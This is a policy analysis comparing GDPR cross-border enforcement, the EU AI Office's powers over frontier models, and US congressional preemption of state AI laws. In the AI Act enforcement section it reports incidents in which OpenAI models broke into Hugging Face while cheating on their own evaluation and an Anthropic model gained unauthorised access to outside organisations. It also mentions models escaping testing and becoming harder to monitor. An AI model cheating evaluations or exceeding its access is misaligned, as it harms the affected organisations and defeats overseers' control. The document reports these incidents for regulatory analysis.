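| Other authorities object | 4 weeks |
| Lead authority refers the dispute to the Board | 3 months |
| Board checks whether the objections qualify | 4 weeks |
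| Company comments on new points | 2 weeks |
| Board decides | 2 months, plus 2 weeks without a two-thirds majority |
| Lead authority adopts the final decision | 1 month |

The total is about 37 months, and a revised draft could add more. The WhatsApp investigation produced its draft after 24 months, which would have met the new deadline if Ireland had claimed the extension. A normal case without objections should take about a year and a half.

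Missing a deadline does not invalidate a decision, so companies cannot escape a fine just because the authority was slow. But courts must take missed deadlines into account when a complainant argues that the authority failed to handle the complaint. If the lead authority uses the extension and still produces no draft, another authority that had warned of a need to act can impose provisional measures in its own country without proving urgency.

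The regulation does not change who leads a case, the open clauses, or authorities' budgets. National procedural law still applies where the regulation sets no rule, and the Irish law firm Matheson notes in *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* that purely domestic cases fall outside it. Sweden's parliament objected even to this limited change on subsidiarity grounds, according to the European Parliament's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2025). But the Board will have to publish yearly figures on the length of cross-border cases, rejected complaints and fines, which should make comparisons like those above more reliable.

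### Which failures would follow frontier developers

A frontier AI law that copied the GDPR's one-stop-shop would almost certainly concentrate cases in Ireland again, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all run their main European operations from Dublin. The Irish authority would lead on nearly every American model, and its pace would determine how quickly the law was enforced across the EU. The GDPR already covers these companies' use of personal data in training, and the EDPB (2026) is preparing joint guidelines with the Commission, including its AI Office, on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together.

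Review by other authorities would probably work less well for frontier AI than it did against WhatsApp. Few officials can judge within four weeks whether a developer properly tested if its model could help someone make biological weapons, which is harder than judging whether a privacy notice is clear. Even under the GDPR, German authorities raised 101 of the 289 reported objections, so a few well-staffed countries already do much of the checking. Many states would also be slow to take part. They had to name a national contact point under the AI Act by August 2025, but the Commission's list had only eight of the 27 in March 2026 (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

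Slow enforcement would do more harm under frontier AI rules than it does in privacy cases. A fine after three years can still deter a company from misusing data, and a messaging app may not have changed much in that time. A frontier AI developer could have replaced its model several times in the same period, and anyone who used the original for a cyberattack would already have finished. Deadlines measured in months for requesting information and restricting a model would help more than faster fines.

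Other weaknesses of the GDPR would matter less. Its authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year and must handle each one, but most frontier duties concern reports and safety tests, which give individuals no direct reason to complain. With perhaps a dozen developers to supervise, authorities would also have fewer chances to interpret the same rule differently. Differences would reappear among the thousands of companies that build products on the developers' models, because national authorities supervise those companies under the AI Act.

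Having many authorities can also make enforcement faster. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and new user controls. The Italian authority did not have to wait for a lead authority because OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time. Once OpenAI had set up in Ireland, Italy could act that quickly only through the urgency procedure.

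A national order of this kind protects people from what a service does to them, such as collecting their data, but does little about dangers that cross borders, such as cyberattacks or stolen model weights. The EU therefore had good reason to make the AI Office the single enforcer for general-purpose models. But no group of other authorities can raise the AI Office's fines as the Board raised WhatsApp's, so drafters who choose a central enforcer need to give states another way to challenge decisions they consider too weak.

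## Enforcing one law from the centre under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has the central enforcer that the GDPR lacks, but only for general-purpose models, which the European Commission supervises through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the duties on AI systems, the products that companies build with models, as OpenAI built ChatGPT with GPT-5. Marcelin calls this split in enforcement a hybrid and notes that researchers consider national enforcement the dominant part.

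If a bank in Milan buys a credit-scoring program that runs on a French company's model, Italian authorities supervise the program and the bank's use of it, while the AI Office supervises the model. The model's developer would deal with the same office if it were based in Dublin or San Francisco, whereas under the GDPR's one-stop-shop a company's lead regulator depends on where in the EU it has its main establishment.

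### From a training run to the code of practice

A model usually comes under the strictest duties when its developer calculates that training has passed the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and notifies the Commission. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts.

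Developers can contest the classification. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) expected such disputes to reach the EU courts, especially over models below the threshold, and warned that rich developers could use them to delay the stricter duties. Amazon and Zalando had already sued over their status as very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the EU's General Court dismissed both cases in 2025. A lawsuit does not suspend an EU decision unless a judge orders it, so developers would probably gain less time than Novelli and colleagues feared.

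Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including through deliberate attacks on their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the machines that run it. The code of practice sets out concrete steps for meeting these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only developers of systemic-risk models need the safety and security chapter.

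Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed. Meta has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it fulfils them. Signatories can cite the code as evidence of compliance, although it does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives a machine maker. They also agree to send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a risk report on each new systemic-risk model, so the Office should learn more from them than from Meta without having to ask.

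### Requests, evaluations, orders and fines

The duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, request changes and impose fines, and it can use the first three powers before opening a formal case.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the company has to provide and by when. If the company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

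The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluating a model. The Commission can ask for access to the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and can ask to inspect and change the model's internal state during testing. It can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, because a developer could otherwise learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

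The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must first consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but shrinks the pool of candidates, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the developers.

If the results are worrying, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it may first hold a structured dialogue. Withdrawal works well for a model that the developer serves over the internet, but it does little about copies of the weights that users have already downloaded.

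In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence points to a breach. Frontier AI needs this kind of quick restriction, but the power is open to legal challenge. It appears only in the implementing regulation, not in the Act's own articles on models, and an implementing regulation may not add to the law it implements. A developer that received such an order would almost certainly raise this in court.

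The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for intentional or negligent breaches at 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so developers with lower turnover still risk fines of up to €15 million.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and it may ignore anything that arrives later. The company's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file, while its own staff get versions without other firms' secrets. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine. The procedure sets no deadline for finishing a case, unlike the new GDPR procedure for national authorities.

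### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes a change in tone in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The firm had found the Office very cooperative until then. In the August letters, the Office assumed that companies had already checked whether the rules covered them, written their documentation, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. It asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions.

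Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests about safety, while others had not because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The requests asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many had published little or nothing about their training data, although the Act had for a year required them to publish a summary of it.

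The harder cases came from the summer's incidents. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) recounts that two OpenAI models, including the flagship Sol, broke into Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on their own evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 9 October, *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control the same day, according to *AI Scientific Panel* (European Commission).

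Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office judged insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had not announced a model evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine.

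The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents them as a test of whether the law applies to models that escape during testing. The lawyers in Constantin's account conclude that the Commission has no authority over the tests because the Act exempts research and testing before release.

The Commission has two possible replies. The first is that the Act excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. A developer can answer that it planned only a closed test. The better reply is that systemic-risk duties apply throughout a model's life, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines count from the start of its main training run. The exemption still helps a developer much more if it was testing the model before release when the model escaped than if the model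 was already on the EU market, even though the danger to others is the same.

The Commission started much faster than Ireland did in the WhatsApp case, where other authorities waited two years to see a draft decision. But after four months of letters, the Commission has not determined whether OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

### National authorities miss their deadline

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems on sale, and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI systems. Seven months later, only eight had a contact point on the Commission's list. The latest count, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, dates from 17 June 2026.

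| Progress by 17 June 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Both authorities named | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One authority named, or only a bill or announcement | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither authority named | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

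Germany, France and Spain, three of the EU's four largest economies, were among the states without a full set of authorities. Spain had founded an AI agency in 2023 but was still waiting for the law that would complete its system. States also chose very different structures. Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies.

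All 27 states had meanwhile named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, a task that only required them to list existing organisations. A market surveillance authority usually needs a national law, a budget and specialists.

The delays have done limited harm so far because legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems. But the Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and most of its labelling duties since August 2026. In June, Belgium still had no market surveillance authority that could act against a local company for publishing an unlabelled deepfake.

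### Powers that moved to the AI Office in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of July 2026, gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Under the amended Act, the Office has exclusive power over systems built by the same corporate group as their model, and over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Several fields remain with the member states, mostly where a specialist supervisor already exists.

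| Case | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | AI Office |
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on that model | AI Office |
| An AI feature in Google Search | AI Office |
| A Portuguese start-up's recruitment tool built on OpenAI's model | National authority |
| An employer that sorts job applications with ChatGPT | National authority |
| A developer's own agent, sold to run a water plant's pumps as a safety component | National authority |

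The incident at the Portuguese water company in the earlier example would therefore involve two supervisors. The AI Office would check whether the developer had assessed its model properly, and a Portuguese authority would deal with the pump system. As of June, Portugal had announced which authority would do this work but had not completed its designations.

The Office has stronger powers over these systems than over models in some ways. It can enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company resists. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not demand the Office's file.

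The Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. For a company with €50 billion in yearly turnover, that is about €6.8 million a day. The Act does not provide for inspections or daily penalties in the case of general-purpose models. So the Office could inspect OpenAI's Dublin offices over ChatGPT, but would have to rely on requests, evaluations and fines for the underlying model.

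The amendment also changes who chooses the examiner when a system under the Office's supervision needs an outside assessment before sale. The developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The developer still pays, but it no longer hires its own examiner the way PIP did for its breast implants. The change will affect few systems, because most need no outside assessment.

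### Too few staff, and too much trust in developers

The most common objection is that the AI Office is too small. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Stan gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, mostly with technical backgrounds. By these counts, the safety and compliance teams together have roughly 70 to 80 people, compared with 260 at Ireland's data protection authority in 2024.

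Defenders can fairly answer that the Irish authority handles thousands of complaints, while the Office has perhaps a dozen frontier developers to watch and about six people for each. Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on those developers. The Office also has the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members the European Commission appointed in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

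This reply was stronger before July, when the amendment made the Office responsible for every chatbot whose maker also built the model and for AI on the largest platforms. The amendment promised the Office only "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, an increase of about a quarter, but whether the Office gets them depends on the 2027 budget. Without them, its model specialists will probably spend part of their time on chatbot labels.

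The Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Developers count their own training operations, choose most of their own tests and report their own incidents. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

With full access, the Office can check some of these claims, for example by rerunning a biology test and comparing the scores. It cannot easily discover a training run that a developer never declared, or a breach that the developer kept to itself, unless someone reports it. Mätzler reports that the Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for companies that build on other firms' models. The Office also rejected the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, which suggests that it doesn't take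 developers at their word, but only an evaluation would show whether it can test what they say.

### A regulator that also negotiates trade

The Commission negotiates trade deals for the whole EU, and most of the developers it supervises are American. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. An official preparing to fine a frontier developer knows that tariffs on German cars could follow. The AI Act requires national authorities to be independent, but the AI Office is part of the Commission and answers to the same commissioners who set trade policy.

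Moving enforcement to the member states would not remove American pressure. Ireland depends more on American technology companies than the EU as a whole does, and a tariff aimed at Europe would hit Ireland no matter who had imposed the fine. The Commission also has a long record of fining American companies despite their government's protests, most recently Google.

A separate EU agency would be a more promising remedy. Novelli and colleagues compared placing tasks inside the Commission, placing them in an agency at arm's length, and mixing the two, which they favoured. The European Securities and Markets Authority already supervises credit rating agencies directly and can fine them. An AI agency could decide on tests and fines while the Commission kept trade policy, though governments could still put pressure on the agency's budget and appointments.

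### What national authorities would lose

Central enforcement could also fail to use national supervisors' expertise. Novelli and colleagues point out that banks have used machine learning for decades and that banking authorities have long experience of checking those models. A single office in Brussels is unlikely to know as much about Spanish mortgages or Finnish power grids as national supervisors do. The amendment largely meets this objection because it leaves the supervision of financial institutions, critical infrastructure, the courts, law enforcement and regulated products to national authorities. National experts can also join the Office's investigations if their authority agrees.

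For frontier models, member states would have to get expertise from the EU. Few of the states that struggled even to name an authority could hire a team to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. According to EUR-Lex, member states can call on the Scientific Panel instead.

The greater risk is that only the AI Office will understand these models, leaving nobody else able to tell whether it is too lenient. National authorities can put some pressure on the Office. If one has good reason to suspect that a system the Office supervises breaks the rules, it can send a reasoned request through its country's contact point. The Office must then say within four months whether it will act, and give its reasons if it will not. National authorities may also ask the Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models when their own work requires it, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply.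 Legislators could extend the four-month rule to requests about models, and require the Office to publish its reasons when it declines to act.

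## Deciding whether US states may go further than Congress

An EU member state can ask the AI Office to act if it finds the Office too lenient, but has almost no power to pass a stricter law on AI models. American states still have that power, and California, New York and Illinois have used it to regulate frontier AI. Congress has debated since 2025 whether to take it away, and the Constitution limits how Congress can share the work of regulating AI with the states.

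### Why Congress cannot issue a directive

Lawyers call the ban on ordering states to regulate the anti-commandeering doctrine, and the Supreme Court developed it in three main cases.

In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court considered a federal statute that told states to arrange for the disposal of low-level radioactive waste produced on their territory. A state that failed to do so would have to take ownership of the waste and pay for any harm it caused. The Court struck down that provision because it forced states to legislate on Congress's instructions. It reasoned that voters would blame state politicians for a decision made in Washington. A directive creates the same confusion about who is responsible, since a national parliament passes a law whose content the EU has largely settled.

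In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court extended the anti-commandeering doctrine to state and local officials, striking down a federal requirement that they run background checks on handgun buyers. Congress therefore could not order California's emergency office to collect incident reports for the federal government.

*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) concerned a federal statute that forbade states to authorise sports betting. The Court held that Congress can neither forbid a state legislature to pass a law nor require it to pass one. Most preemption clauses are worded as prohibitions on states ("no state may adopt or enforce"), but the Court held that such a clause is valid if in substance it regulates private parties, either by giving them duties or by giving them a right to act subject only to federal rules. The clause in the federal law that deregulated airlines is valid because it lets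 airlines set their own fares.

A ban on state AI laws is legally safe if it is part of a statute that regulates developers. A ban without federal rules is easier to challenge, although its defenders could argue that it gives developers a right to operate free of state rules.

### What Congress can do instead

Congress can set a floor, as it does for wages. The federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and about 30 states require more.

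Congress can set a ceiling on state regulation. In 2003 California passed a law banning commercial email to people who had not agreed to receive it, with damages of $1,000 per message. Two weeks before the ban was due to start, the president signed the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets companies send such email until the recipient objects. The Act displaced any state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, except for rules against deception.

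Congress can also influence state laws by attaching conditions to federal funding. A 1984 statute withheld part of a state's highway funds if it let people under 21 buy alcohol, and within four years every state had complied. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in 1987 because the amount at stake was small. In 2012 it ruled that threatening to withhold all of a state's existing funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, was coercive.

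Another option is to let states run a federal scheme. Federal workplace safety rules apply everywhere by default, but a state can substitute its own if the federal agency finds them at least as effective. More than 20 states have done so. California used this freedom in 2005 to require water and shade for outdoor workers in hot weather, when no federal heat standard existed. This arrangement closely resembles a directive, but it avoids the worst problem of NIS2 because the federal rules stay in force when a state does nothing.

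Finally, Congress can impose a ceiling and exempt one state. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission standards for new cars, but California, which regulated cars before Congress did, can ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a waiver. Other states may then copy California's standard, so carmakers face two standards at most. The agency has granted more than 100 waivers since 1967.

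In 2025 Congress cancelled three waivers, including one for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority void a recent agency rule. The Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had advised that the waivers were not rules. President Trump signed the measures on 12 June 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

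A waiver would suit frontier AI in one respect, because most large American developers are based in California. But the 2025 vote shows how easily a hostile majority can end such an exemption, and a developer might put off spending on compliance in the hope that this would happen.

### From the moratorium to the Colorado lawsuit

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium covered laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to build or use. A 2024 Colorado law required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. The moratorium would have blocked that law, and Congress offered no federal rule to replace it.

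The digital rights group EFF objected that states had responded faster than Congress to harms from new technology, and that the moratorium could freeze regulation for a decade. The Senate made the moratorium a condition on broadband money, and negotiators shortened it to five years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then forced a vote to remove it, which the Senate did in July by 99 votes to 1. The administration also failed to get preemption into a second bill that year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

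President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with burdensome laws. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so the task force has to show that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) notes that opponents threatened to challenge the order in court, and that the Federal Communications Commission said it might also try to displace state AI laws.

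Colorado was the first target. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in April 2026, arguing that the discrimination law violated its freedom of speech, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May, before the court ruled on whether the law was constitutional, Colorado's legislature replaced it with SB 189, a law less onerous for businesses.

The lawsuit was probably not the only cause, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once under pressure from companies and the governor. Still, the case suggests that the federal government can weaken a state law without winning in court or in Congress. A state with a larger legal budget, such as California, would be better able to resist.

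### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that was the first serious attempt to combine federal duties with preemption. For three years it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. It defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. State laws on the use of AI and laws of general application would have survived. The draft's own duties on transparency and audits would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

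The sponsors used two terms for the draft's effect on existing state laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. It says the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarking. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft itself does not distinguish between the two terms.

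Texas's AI law is a harder test. One provision bans developing an AI system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. In their document, the sponsors promise to preserve generally applicable laws on child abuse material, but the Texas ban is specific to AI and applies to development. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) concludes that the draft would almost certainly have displaced the ban.

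Bullock's reasoning matters for any clause that separates development from use. Courts have often looked past a state law's wording to its effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses because it in effect regulated how they operated. By the same logic, a state law that regulates chatbots could be struck down if a company can obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock cites Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act as one that might or might not survive.

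A state might require that chatbots never encourage a child to self-harm. A company that licenses someone else's model might comply by adding a filter, which would count as deployment. The model's developer might find that only further training works reliably, which would count as development. The rule could then be valid for one company but not the other, and neither would know until a court ruled.

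Opposition came within hours. DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that it would turn the states' floor into "a federal ceiling". The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raises the questions of where development ends and deployment begins, and whether the states would keep enough room to act on other AI issues.

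### The FRONTIER Act of July

The sponsors narrowed the clause on 23 July, when they introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle them, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the target.

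The Texas ban would survive this version because it falls outside all three areas and protects minors. Illinois's yearly audit would be replaced by a federal compliance audit that developers would have to commission every year. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. That is a reasonable exchange for Illinois residents, provided the federal system works.

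The drafting has three weaknesses that a later bill could avoid.

The word "new" is ambiguous. The sponsors clearly mean the clause to cover existing laws. But a state could argue that an obligation is new only if it goes beyond what federal law already requires. On that reading, Illinois could keep an audit requirement that matched the federal one and enforce it in its own courts.

All three areas concern information, so a state could not require a developer to report on a dangerous model, but the clause does not expressly stop it from banning the model. A law like California's vetoed SB 1047, with its shutdown requirement, might therefore have a stronger case against preemption than the milder law that followed it. A court could still find that a state ban obstructs the bill's federal power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

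The third weakness is timing. The clause has no start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Until it did, a developer could stop reporting to California and have no federal channel to use, though it would have to tell the police about incidents that put lives at imminent risk. The clause also has no end date, unlike the three-year bar in the June draft.

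State attorneys general could still choose to receive the reports and sue for breaches of the federal law. This is a form of cooperative federalism, in which states help run a federal scheme. The sponsors had argued in June that it would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The safeguard is limited, because a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put a state's case on hold. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could probably take the case over and settle it cheaply.

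### The Senate draft and the December bills

Senate negotiators were meanwhile writing their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a senior Democrat) were leading the talks. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody could check exactly which state laws the bill would override. A duty of care that overrode only the three frontier laws would be much easier to defend than one that also overrode rules on chatbots.

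Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Later proposals took a different position on state laws. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

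| Proposal | Operative words or effect | State law as a test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI | Colorado's 2024 discrimination law | Blocked for ten years, with no federal replacement |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development of" a model | Texas's ban on developing AI that impersonates a child in sexual text | Almost certainly blocked for three years |
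| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "new substantive obligations" in three areas | Illinois's yearly audit | Blocked with no end date, replaced by federal audits |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws; no text published | None possible | Unknown |
| FRONTIER (revised), MONITOR and SAFE AI, late 2026 | Stronger state laws survive | Illinois's yearly audit | Survives, so developers may face state and federal checks |

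Keeping state laws would also cover the period before most federal rules take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. The three states' frontier laws would still apply until then, whereas under the July bill they would have lapsed immediately.

### Is there a patchwork?

The sponsors of the July bill wanted to prevent what Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement published with *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). So far, the states have instead moved toward similar rules on frontier safety. New York and Illinois both built on California's text, though Illinois added audits. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Virginia considered licensing independent verifiers but decided only to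 study the idea.

Federal drafters also moved toward the states' text. The June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California. In the seven weeks before the July bill, the sponsors revised several provisions that had differed from the states' laws. They shortened the usual deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois. They also added model deception of the developer to the list of reportable incidents, and required a disclosure filing like the ones in those two states. Congress has not passed a frontier law, but its members can now copy tested text from three states.

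This evidence is limited because three states are a small sample and they converged on duties that companies could accept. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. After a serious accident, states might adopt much stricter rules that differ from one another. Bullock expects this between 2027 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny.

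Other state AI laws, including those on chatbots, discrimination and training data, already differ a good deal. Companies selling AI products across the country face a patchwork of these laws, and some of the differences reflect honest disagreement about children or fairness. State laws vary least in the duties they place on frontier developers over catastrophic risks, so the patchwork argument is weakest for the laws that the July bill singled out.

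### The case for a ceiling

Cost is the most common argument for a ceiling. One developer can easily handle three similar laws, but the burden grows with every state that copies them. If all 50 states enacted Illinois's law and refused to accept one another's paperwork, a large developer would need 50 audits and up to 200 quarterly risk summaries a year. A dozen such developers would need 600 audits, far more than the few qualified firms could do. A federal floor would not prevent this, because each state could still add its own requirements.

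The second argument is that a strict Californian rule on training could in effect bind people in Ohio, who have no vote in California. Only Congress can represent everyone whom such a rule affects. Courts offer little protection against such rules. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farmers were in other states. The problem is more serious for AI, because a farmer can keep a separate herd for California more easily than a developer can train a separate model.

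National security is the strongest ground for federal control. States have no intelligence agencies to tell them which foreign groups are trying to steal a model's weights, and they cannot negotiate with other governments. If ten states each collected detailed reports on how a model might help build a weapon, spies would have ten more offices to steal them from. A state could also force a developer to publish a weakness that the federal government was still trying to fix.

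Bullock also argues that the federal government has more regulatory capacity than the states. Illinois's law requires auditors to be competent and follow accepted standards, but it gives no agency express power to define either requirement, so auditors may compete by being lenient. In California, xAI can satisfy the law with a brief, general safety framework because nobody can require a better one. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing detailed rules. The June draft would have raised annual funding for the department's AI centre, CAISI, from $15 million to $100 million and let CAISI license auditors and revoke their licences.

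Trahan and Obernolte also made a political argument in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that a framework has to survive changes of government, which requires support from both parties. Obernolte had long wanted preemption and Trahan had wanted stronger oversight, so they agreed to the ceiling in exchange for the federal duties. The December bills provide some support for this view, since Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act and only one Republican backs any of the three.

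### What the states answer

States and their defenders can accept many of these points and still reject a federal ceiling. The sponsors of the June draft argued that "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," but a federal floor would solve that problem just as well. Bullock's argument about capacity is a reason for Congress to fund a competent federal regulator, but it does not show that Illinois must stop auditing. Bullock also concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good because it preempts state law so broadly.

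Current frontier laws raise little concern about democracy because they mostly make developers publish or report information, which does not harm people in other states and often helps them. A California order to stop training a model would raise more concern. Congress could respond by overriding that one law, as it did with California's email law in 2003, without barring all 50 states in advance from going further. But Congress acts slowly, and a developer might have to obey the order for a year or more in the meantime.

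The same slowness is a reason to let states go further than Congress. Three states enacted frontier laws within ten months, while Congress had enacted none by early December. A three-year ceiling that began in 2027 would last until 2030, though models' abilities change within months. If Congress failed to update the federal rules during that time, new dangers would go unregulated. The federal drafts that copied state laws also support Roderick Hills's argument that state laws push Congress to regulate.

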